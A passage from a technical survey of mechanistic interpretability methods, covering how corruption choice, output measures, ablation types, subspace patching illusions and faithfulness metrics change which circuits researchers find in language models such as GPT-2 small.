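In the greater-than task, replacing the last two digits of the start year with 01 revealed several heads that Hanna and colleagues had found with path patching, including 7.10 and 9.1. Corrupting the prompt with noise instead revealed a mostly different and much less orderly set of heads. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer by itself. They add that few researchers still use noise to corrupt prompts.

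### Restoring several layers together

Meng and colleagues traced MLP and attention layers by restoring windows of neighbouring layers, because the effects of single layers were very small. A window's score measures the joint effect of its layers, so it doesn't show that any one of them stores the fact.

Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers with the sum of the effects of restoring its layers one at a time. With noise and probability as the output measure, as in the original study, the window's peak was higher by these factors:

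| Window size | Peak for the window ÷ peak for the sum |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

The single-layer effects had only a weak peak, at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda offer two explanations for the difference. Restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from entering between its layers, and several layers may together do something that none can do alone. Single-layer scores leave out both kinds of interaction. The effect of restoring a window is therefore real, but the choice of window can make a modest concentration look like a sharply defined location.

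### What the output measure hides

Even when a component's activation differs between the prompts, a poor output measure can conceal its effect. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer, which has a floor of zero. In denoising, a component that works against the answer can lower the probability only by as much as the corrupted run still gives it:

effect = P(answer, patched) − P(answer, corrupted) ≥ −P(answer, corrupted)

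When Zhang and Nanda changed the last name in the IOI prompt, the corrupted run gave the original answer a probability of 0.03, so no head could score below −0.03. Their cutoff for a negative head was −0.027, which a head could reach only by removing nearly all of that probability. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, so they would have missed it. When they corrupted the prompt with noise instead, the answer kept a probability of 0.13, and both negative name movers passed the cutoff. Neither passed when they used three unrelated names, which lowered the probability to 0.0005.

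The logit difference has no lower bound, and both heads were visible with it in all three cases. Probability should also be less of a problem with noising, which starts from the clean run. The answer had a probability of 0.48 in that run, so removing a negative head can raise it.

Another option is KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution is from that of the clean run. Using it, Zhang and Nanda found both negative name movers when they changed the last name, but neither when they changed the first two.

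The output measure can also change where an effect seems to occur. In the experiments on facts, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLP layers at the subject's last token and divided the total by the corresponding total for the middle tokens of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

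Results measured by probability support Meng and colleagues' emphasis on the last token much more strongly than results measured by logit difference. When the prompt is corrupted with noise and the metric is logit difference, the middle tokens matter more.

Dividing by a small probability can create a peak too. One measure from earlier work on arithmetic divides the gain in the answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. A gain of 0.01 scores 10 if the corrupted-run probability is 0.001, but only 0.1 if it is 0.1. Zhang and Nanda traced an extremely pronounced peak in GPT-J largely to this division.

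They recommend the logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by heads that promote all names equally. This helps when studying how the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but the logit difference would hide the relevant heads in a study of how the model predicts a name at all.

### What an ablation removes and what it adds

Ablation requires choosing a replacement value, much as patching requires choosing a second prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the model. Deletion removes information that later components need, while spoofing inserts false information. The inserted information might be the name "Alice" in a sentence about Mary and John, or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. An ablation score normally includes both kinds of harm, although researchers usually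 want to measure only deletion.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | What it can falsely add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | everything the component writes | a value the component may never produce |
| Mean | its average over the task's prompts | what varies between prompts | a blend that no single prompt produces |
| Resample | its activation on a random prompt from the task | what varies between prompts | details of the other prompt |
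| Counterfactual | its activation on a matched, altered prompt | what the alteration changes | the altered details |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | what varies between prompts | as little as a constant can add |

Li and Janson proposed the last method. For a component with activation A(x) on prompt x, they search for the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x; A ← a), M(x))]

where M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x; A ← a) is its output with the activation fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two. They start from the average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

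No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from fixed values, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Because a constant already removes all information about the individual prompt, Li and Janson attribute any additional damage from zero, mean or resample ablation entirely to spoofing.

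On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this additional damage was large. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation caused 11.1 per cent as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. Nearly nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation score therefore came from the inserted zeros. Optimal ablation also had the highest rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, at 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

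Optimal ablation makes a component appear unimportant if it writes the same vector on every prompt in the task, because the optimal constant is that vector. Mean and resample ablation miss the component for the same reason, and only zero ablation removes it. Optimal ablation can also miss a component that has a backup. In the earlier toy model, the best constant for the primary component A is 0, because the backup C then takes over and the output is right on both prompts.

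Li and Janson also used an optimal constant in place of noise to trace facts in GPT-2 XL. On their test prompts, the right answer had an average probability of 30.6 per cent. Noise reduced this to 12.3 per cent and the constant to 8.7, so noise had left more information about the subject. They then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token of the prompt and measured what share of the lost probability returned:

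| Attention layers restored | With noise | With an optimal constant |
|---|---|---|
| best window | 20.2% | 42.6% (layers 30 to 34) |
| windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

Here noise blurred the location, but it had sharpened the MLP peak in Zhang and Nanda's comparison. The higher peak with the constant is partly due to the method, because Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each component so that restoring the component would recover as much as possible. The low scores in the middle layers are more informative, since the same training did not raise them.

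*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adapts optimal ablation to circuit discovery by calculating a constant for each component in advance. This makes the search practical, but Li and Janson point out that the best constants depend on which other components the researcher ablates.

### Choices in recent studies

Recent work on facts tends to swap subjects. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) patches between prompts such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", with the same list of possible answers in both. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, can generate such pairs by replacing a named person or place with another of the same type. Before the search for a circuit begins, it can also check the length of each pair and measure how much the corruption changes the model's behaviour.

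Ablation remains common, and some researchers repeat their experiments with a second kind. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed the circuits for six tasks in several language models. Removing one task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks harmed the other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits did. Zero ablation could exaggerate the harm to other tasks because it removes computation that every task shares and inserts unusual values, but the conclusions held under mean ablation.

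Using a second ablation method can also overturn a finding. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found on one band of inputs seemed to work slightly better on that band when resample ablation replaced the rest of the model. With mean ablation, the advantage was no longer statistically significant in any model. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from specialisation.

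Changing the corruption doesn't always change the explanation. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of corrupting sequences, including masking and permutation, in a protein model that detects repeats. The choice of corruption affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism. These corruptions all disrupt the same feature, so their results should agree more than those of the IOI corruptions, which disrupt different features.

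### Close and distant prompts

An invented head shows why no replacement is neutral. Whenever a prompt asks for a city, the head adds 4 to the logit of every city and a further 1 to the right one. On "The Colosseum is in the city of", it therefore adds 5 to "Rome" and 4 to "Paris". The score depends on both the replacement and the output measure:

| Replacement for the head's output | Drop in the logit of "Rome" | Drop in "Rome" minus "Paris" |
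|---|---|---|
| from the same question about the Louvre | 1 | 2 |
| average over questions about many cities | about 1 | about 1 |
| from text that doesn't ask for a city | 5 | 1 |
| zeros | 5 | 1 |

The Louvre prompt isolates the head's contribution to selecting the right city but hides its larger contribution, which is to promote cities in general. Unrelated text reveals that larger contribution in the logit of "Rome", but the score no longer shows how much of the effect depends on the Colosseum. Prompts that differ more from the original also change the activations of many other components, and the interaction between the head and the rest of the model tends to grow with that difference.

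In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat importance as depending on both the component and the distribution of clean and corrupted inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when searching for components, because these help narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend varying everything the proposed explanation mentions.

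*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares patching from a matched prompt with two controls. The first patches in activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different, randomly chosen tokens, to show how much of the recovery doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The second patches the same number of random heads from outside the circuit, to show how much recovery almost any heads would produce. The result counts as evidence for the circuit only if the matched prompt restores more of the behaviour than either control. Neither control can reveal a head whose output is the same on the matched prompt and the prompt under study.

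## Patches that succeed through pathways the model does not use

In most of the errors so far, a method missed a mechanism or ranked it too low. Patching can also mislead by producing exactly the expected change in the output through a route that the model never uses on ordinary text. The clearest examples come from patching a single direction in a component's activation and leaving the rest unchanged.

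Researchers patch directions because one component often carries several pieces of information at once, apparently each along its own direction. Let s be the component's activation on the prompt that supplies the new value (the source), and t its activation on the prompt that receives it (the target). A patch along a direction v of length 1 gives

patched activation = t + ((s − t) · v) v

The direction v usually comes from a search. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find one that makes the patched model give the answer the source prompt calls for. Patching a whole component replaces t with s and requires no search.

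### A direction that combines two inactive ones

Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when a sentence has some feature and −1 when it doesn't, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, although changing it would affect later layers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

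Now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference s − t is (2, 0), its dot product with v is √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1). The result is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the answer changes. Patching the other way gives (0, −1), so the answer follows the feature. Yet patching either number alone has no effect, because no later layer uses the first and patching the second replaces 0 with 0. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0), which correctly has no effect either.

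Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They chose the MLP block in layer 8, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. This block computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. They used DAS to find a direction that carries the order of the two names, and patched between sentences that differ only in that order:

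| Patch at the last word | Fall in the logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| whole hidden activation of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

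The learned MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but most of this effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. The residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect in the equivalent test. Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

When the whole block is patched, later layers could compensate and hide a real contribution from the MLP. This seems unlikely here, because Makelov and colleagues found that the MLP's output along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention barely distinguished the two name orders before the patch.

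"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" predicts directions like this in any MLP block that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The block reads the stream, so its hidden activations vary with the feature, and its output matrix can write in the direction that the later component reads. The block needs no learned role in the task. Even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, it was possible to find a direction with a stronger effect than the original one.

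"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" describes directions in GPT-2 XL's MLP activations that change a recalled fact when patched, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when the part of each direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output was removed, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. The paper also shows that, in layers 20 to 35, the edits Meng and colleagues use to rewrite facts are nearly equivalent to changing the MLP's activation along one direction, so an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

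### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They agree that the geometry will be common, but see it as a fact about how networks represent information.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" uses a toy network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The network seems to pass x to the output through the third number. But patching the hidden layer from a run on x′ into a run on x along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output to x′, just as patching the third number does.

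Wu and colleagues applied the test for disconnected parts to the genuine direction, (0, 0, 1). The part that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only this part from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full effect, so the test would wrongly reject the direction.

This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, and if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the patch gives 5. Rescaling reduces the loss here, although Wu and colleagues expected it to increase the loss. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with one output has only one connected direction in its hidden layer. So the toy network shows that the test can fail to distinguish the two directions, but not that it rejects genuine ones.

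They object that flipping 4.2 per cent of predictions amounts to finding nothing. They also note that the logit difference can halve without changing any prediction, for example when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The point about the logit difference is true, but it applies to most single components, since several heads usually contribute to the answer. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because each direction was trained on one pair of facts and may do no more than produce one particular answer.

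The two groups hardly disagree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues reran the IOI experiment, the best direction in the residual stream flipped 70 per cent of predictions and the best one in an MLP flipped 4 per cent. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

Researchers still disagree about whether a component is the right unit of explanation. In the two-number example, we could say that the sum and the difference of the two numbers both carry the feature and that their effects cancel. Patching along the diagonal changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but think it less likely, because near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in block after block, including blocks with random weights. Wu and colleagues think a well-supported case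 would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. On either reading, MLP 8 as a whole does not pass on the order of the names in the intact model.

### States that no prompt produces

The patched state (0, 1) is off-distribution, since the second number is 0 on every prompt. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked whether common interventions generally produce such states. They tried adding the average difference in activations between two classes of prompt, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and using a variant of DAS. All three moved the states of language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters further from the natural distribution than the natural baseline. The study measured the size of the shift but not how often individual interventions left the distribution.

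They also prove that patching individual numbers must eventually produce a state outside the natural set unless each number varies independently of the others. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, taking the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc at a distance of √2r from the origin.

The same argument applies to whole components if we list each component's output as one entry. The S-inhibition heads, for example, normally encode the same position for the repeated name. Patching one of them gives the name movers conflicting positions, a combination that no ordinary sentence would produce, even though each output is natural on its own. Path patching produces mixed inputs for the same reason. Replacing the residual stream at every position of a layer avoids the problem because the result is exactly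 the source prompt's state.

Leaving the natural distribution is not always harmful. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless for many purposes if the later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a small network assigns class A when the sum of its hidden units is positive. One of these units computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit is 0 on all four. Subtracting the class B mean from the class A mean gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit is now 0.5 and the other hidden units are 0. The network switches to class A as predicted, but entirely through a unit that no natural state activates.

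Activating a hidden pathway is not a problem if the goal is only to show that adding a vector can control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the network normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling the two kinds of departure apart. They added a training penalty that keeps patched states close to natural ones with the same feature values. This reduced the overall shift, but they note that a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway.

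### Planting pathways to test detectors

In a real model, nobody knows which successful patches used the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added hidden pathways of their own to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each configuration contains 24 extra units that compute

ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP block, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The units are therefore silent on all of those prompts. If a patch pushes x past b, they can change the answer. To label a successful patch, the experimenters switch the units off and check whether the answer flips back.

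They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, on tasks that require a verb to agree with its subject or a pronoun to match a person's gender. The interventions included average differences, directions from DAS, and whole-state patches, which replace the residual stream at one token.

One plausible way to detect a wrong-mechanism success is to measure how far the patched state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen compared this with a test further downstream. They rerun the patched model while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it takes on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The scores below are AUCs for ranking wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones, so 0.5 is chance. They give the range across the four models on the gender task:

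| Planted pathway | Distance to the nearest natural state | Downstream test |
|---|---|---|
| new units that write to the output | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–0.89 |
| extra input to one existing neuron | 0.25–0.40 | 0.87–0.94 |
| extra input to 64 neurons | 0.31–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 |
| extra input to 128 neurons, each kept within its natural range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 |

Patches that succeed through a planted pathway tend to be closer to natural states than genuine successes, so distance from natural states does worse than chance at detecting them. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted units let a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one. On the agreement task, distance never scored above 0.62.

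The downstream test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 across both tasks when individual neurons left their natural range. These scores overstate how well it works, because holding a silent unit at its natural value of zero is almost the same operation as the one that defines the label. Liu and Chen treat these cases as a sanity check. The last row is more informative: only the combination of neuron values is unusual there, and the test becomes unreliable. First projecting the activations onto nearby natural ones raised the scores in both Pythia models to between 0.73 and 0.85, but left Qwen at 0.48 on the gender task.

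When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task in models with one of the first three kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of its successful patches depended mainly on the planted units. On the agreement task in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, the figure was at most 7 per cent. A penalty for unnatural downstream activity cut the share on GPT-2's gender task from nearly all to under 5 per cent. The penalty did not help when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. Fewer patches succeeded, but at least 92 per cent of those that did still used the planted units.

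### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the downstream test to the original models. They counted a success as suspicious if holding the neurons within range removed more than the model's typical preference for the right answer. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successes from standard interventions were suspicious. For whole-state patches, the figure was 0.0 per cent in all four models.

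The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on the agreement task, when DAS could use neither its usual direction nor the strongest direction of variation in the residual stream. It succeeded on only 6 per cent of examples, and 49 of those 154 successes, about 30 per cent, were suspicious. All 49 came from patches at the last token and involved neurons that are active on normal prompts but that the patch had driven outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may react to the test itself.

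The near-zero figures are evidence mainly against wrong-mechanism successes in which single neurons leave their range. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80 to 94 per cent of these, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which no neuron left its range. It also ignores attention and every position except the last. The whole-state result is weak evidence about patching a single head, because a whole-state patch replaces the entire residual stream at one token, while a single-head patch leaves the other heads' outputs from the target prompt in place.

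### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the IOI table, one direction of the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole stream, 140.7 against 123.6 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the source and target states, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to each direction. For small changes, the effect of patching along a direction d is approximately

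effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we split the state into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each one add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching some of these directions can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the remaining directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign.

The two-number example is an extreme case. There Δ is (2, 0) and w is (0, 1), so patching the whole state has no effect. Patching along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 1, and patching along the perpendicular diagonal (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −1. In less extreme cases, patching one direction inflates a real effect. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole state has an effect of 1, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207.

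DAS tends to choose such directions because its usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable. Training therefore favours directions that push the output further than the source prompt would. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. Across 14 models, DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, with medians between 1.64 and 3.00 times its size depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the prompt, the result was typically within about 3 per cent of the target.

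At earlier layers of six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4 per cent of the effect of changing the prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz tried to allow for redundancy by also patching each site together with one other part of the sentence, but this test could still miss a signal with copies in several places.

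These numbers look much worse than Liu and Chen's at least partly because the two studies count different things. Tanyel and Ayvaz count any significant excess, however small, while Liu and Chen count only patches that change the answer and rely heavily on MLP neurons outside their normal range. Much of the excess also travels through later attention patterns, which Liu and Chen's test does not cover. Freezing those patterns removed three quarters of DAS's total effect at the 4,300 sites.

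A direction can be correct even if patching it has an inflated effect. Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for their residual stream direction, including that the S-inhibition heads write to it. But a larger effect than that of patching the whole state is not evidence that a search has isolated the feature more cleanly. DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching on CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating features. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the difference to the training objective.

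### What carries over to whole components

Training cannot inflate the result of an ordinary patch of a head or MLP block, because the patch has no direction to train. Such a patch also cannot combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one inside the component, because it copies only values that the component produces together. The risk returns when two components normally cancel each other.

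Grant and colleagues give an example that applies directly if we treat each number as a component's output:

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

h₁ equals h₂ on every prompt, so the two cancel and the answer depends on h₃ and h₄. Let the target be (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. Patching only h₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, the source's answer. This makes h₂ appear to decide the answer, although h₁ cancels it on every prompt. Patching h₁ and h₂ together leaves y at 1.

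Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practice, but the heads that erase L0H2's output in GELU-4L come close to it. Whole-state patches can also overshoot if they cover only some positions. In Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the residual stream only at the adjective and verb of a film review. In two layers, this changed the model's judgement about 1.2 times as much as switching to the other review did.

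## The same circuit measured again with other settings

A circuit's faithfulness score, like the effect of a single patch, depends on what the experimenter replaces, where, and with what. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then remeasured several published circuits with other settings.

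### The IOI circuit's score

For the IOI circuit, the score is the share of the logit difference that remains:

faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference of the circuit alone) / (logit difference of the full model)

Wang and colleagues obtained 87 per cent. They replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output over prompts with three unrelated names, and did the same to the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. Their circuit also specifies which heads feed which, but this test leaves all the connections between the remaining heads intact. Miller and colleagues varied the test:

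| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| cut every connection outside the circuit, not only whole heads | much higher |
| use activations from one other prompt instead of an average | lower, though not significantly when cutting connections |
| ignore token positions | lower |
| average over more prompts with unrelated names | higher |
| calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

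Cutting connections and distinguishing between token positions best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, and the median score with those settings was well over 100 per cent.

A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Suppose the heads in a circuit add 5 to the logit difference and the heads outside it subtract 1. The full model's logit difference is then 4, the circuit's is 5, and the score is 125 per cent. Cutting connections could also raise the score, if a negative name mover stays in the circuit but loses some of the inputs that normally make it suppress the right name. A score below zero means that the circuit alone gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. In both cases the circuit behaves differently from the full model, so a circuit that scores 125 per cent describes the model no better than one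 that scores 75.

The order of averaging matters because the score is a ratio. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the averages are equal and the score is 100 per cent. Scoring each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. The score can be very large when the full model's logit difference is near zero. For example, a difference of 3 for the circuit and 0.01 for the model gives 30,000 per cent. Miller and colleagues found outliers of that size. Scores for the middle half of the prompts still spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit reproduces the model's average much better than its results on individual prompts.

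### The replacement changes the task

Some of these disagreements have no correct answer. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled model that outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing that signal with the one from another input changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros breaks the model. An earlier benchmark had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, so three automatic search methods that relied on replacements from other inputs seemed to make errors. When Miller and colleagues removed such connections from the benchmark's circuit and had all three methods score connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

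In trained models, the replacement activations can supply an answer. Pythia-2.8B can recall which of three sports an athlete plays. If average activations replace the model's own everywhere, it is right about a third of the time, which is chance. If the replacements come from an athlete in another sport, it is right 0 per cent of the time, because they supply the wrong sport. The published circuit also scores 0 with these replacements. Its discoverers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this score doesn't refute their work.

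The gap between two settings can be even larger. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduces the CircuitKIT software, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) looked for a circuit behind refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with those from harmless requests, the circuit recovered 85 per cent of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests. When they used zeros instead, the score was −261 per cent, and the circuit leaned towards complying with harmful requests.

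### Circuit size depends on the threshold

Researchers also compare circuits by size, and a size means little without the faithfulness it achieves. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 small further in two ways. One model received ordinary training. The other received adversarial training, which exposes a model to small changes in its token embeddings chosen to do as much damage as possible. Both models still solved more than 99 per cent of IOI prompts. Elimadi ranked each model's 32,491 connections with EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection, and counted how many each model needed to reach a given faithfulness:

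| Faithfulness required | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a threshold of 70 per cent, the ordinary model appears simpler than the adversarially trained one. At 85 per cent the two appear equal, and at 95 per cent the ordinary model needs eight times as many connections. The counts come from a coarse grid, so the ties are approximate. Elimadi doesn't regard anything below 85 per cent as a circuit. That excludes the reversal at 70 per cent, but the comparison still depends on the threshold. The adversarially trained model also needed fewer connections at 90 and 95 per cent in a second pair of models trained on different text.

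*MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, avoids choosing one threshold. Each method submits circuits of up to ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model to all of it, and *MIB* calculates the faithfulness f of each one:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference between the answers to the original and the altered prompt, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, so zero is best. A circuit with f at 125 per cent raises the CPR but worsens the CMD. The two scores separate aims that researchers had often mixed. CPR measures how well a method finds the parts that help with a task, and CMD measures how closely those parts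 reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes.

The benchmark fixes the altered prompt for every question, which removes one source of disagreement. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models, plus a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which parts to keep did best. However, an average over sizes can hide a result like Elimadi's. In that case, the area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for the ordinary model and 0.60 for the other, which favours the ordinary model even though it needs far more connections at 95 per cent. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method that correctly finds strong components working against the answer will include them in its small circuits, which lowers f and worsens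 the CMD.

### Do automated methods find the known heads?

Seth and colleagues ran six automated methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with a list of 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit:

| Method | Faithfulness, corrupted activations outside the circuit | Faithfulness, zeros outside the circuit | Known heads found, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
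| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

The methods recovered between 0 and 67 per cent of the known heads, and a method's faithfulness didn't predict how many it recovered. CD-T, which traces how much of each activation contributes to the prediction, scored well on both measures of faithfulness but found none of the known heads.

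This is weaker evidence against the published circuit than it seems. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components are MLP blocks, which could not match anything on Wang and colleagues' list. They searched only for attention heads, because they expected the task to consist of moving information between words. The columns also describe different sets of components. The recovery figures cover the top 15, whereas circuits at this setting keep about 70 per cent of all components. CD-T's full circuit may well contain known heads that it ranked lower, and a circuit that keeps most of the model should be fairly faithful. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor result partly to their procedure, which forced ACDC's connections into a fixed number of components. The comparison also used only one random seed.

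The two faithfulness scores also differ in other models. For EAP-IG circuits in six model families on two tasks, the score with corrupted activations was at least 0.91, while the score with zeros ranged from 0.24 to 1.00.

### Circuits that any task would share

Faithfulness also doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani tested this in five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, IOI and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10 per cent of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the prompts. Ablating a task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself.

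They scored components with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. Scores from the two methods had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. To compare the circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number of parts in either:

| Circuits compared | Average overlap |
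|---|---|
| same task, EAP-IG and RelP | 0.23 |
| different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 |

Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Much of the overlap between tasks consisted of MLP blocks, which made up more than 90 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits in both Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the beginning-of-text marker, whatever the task.

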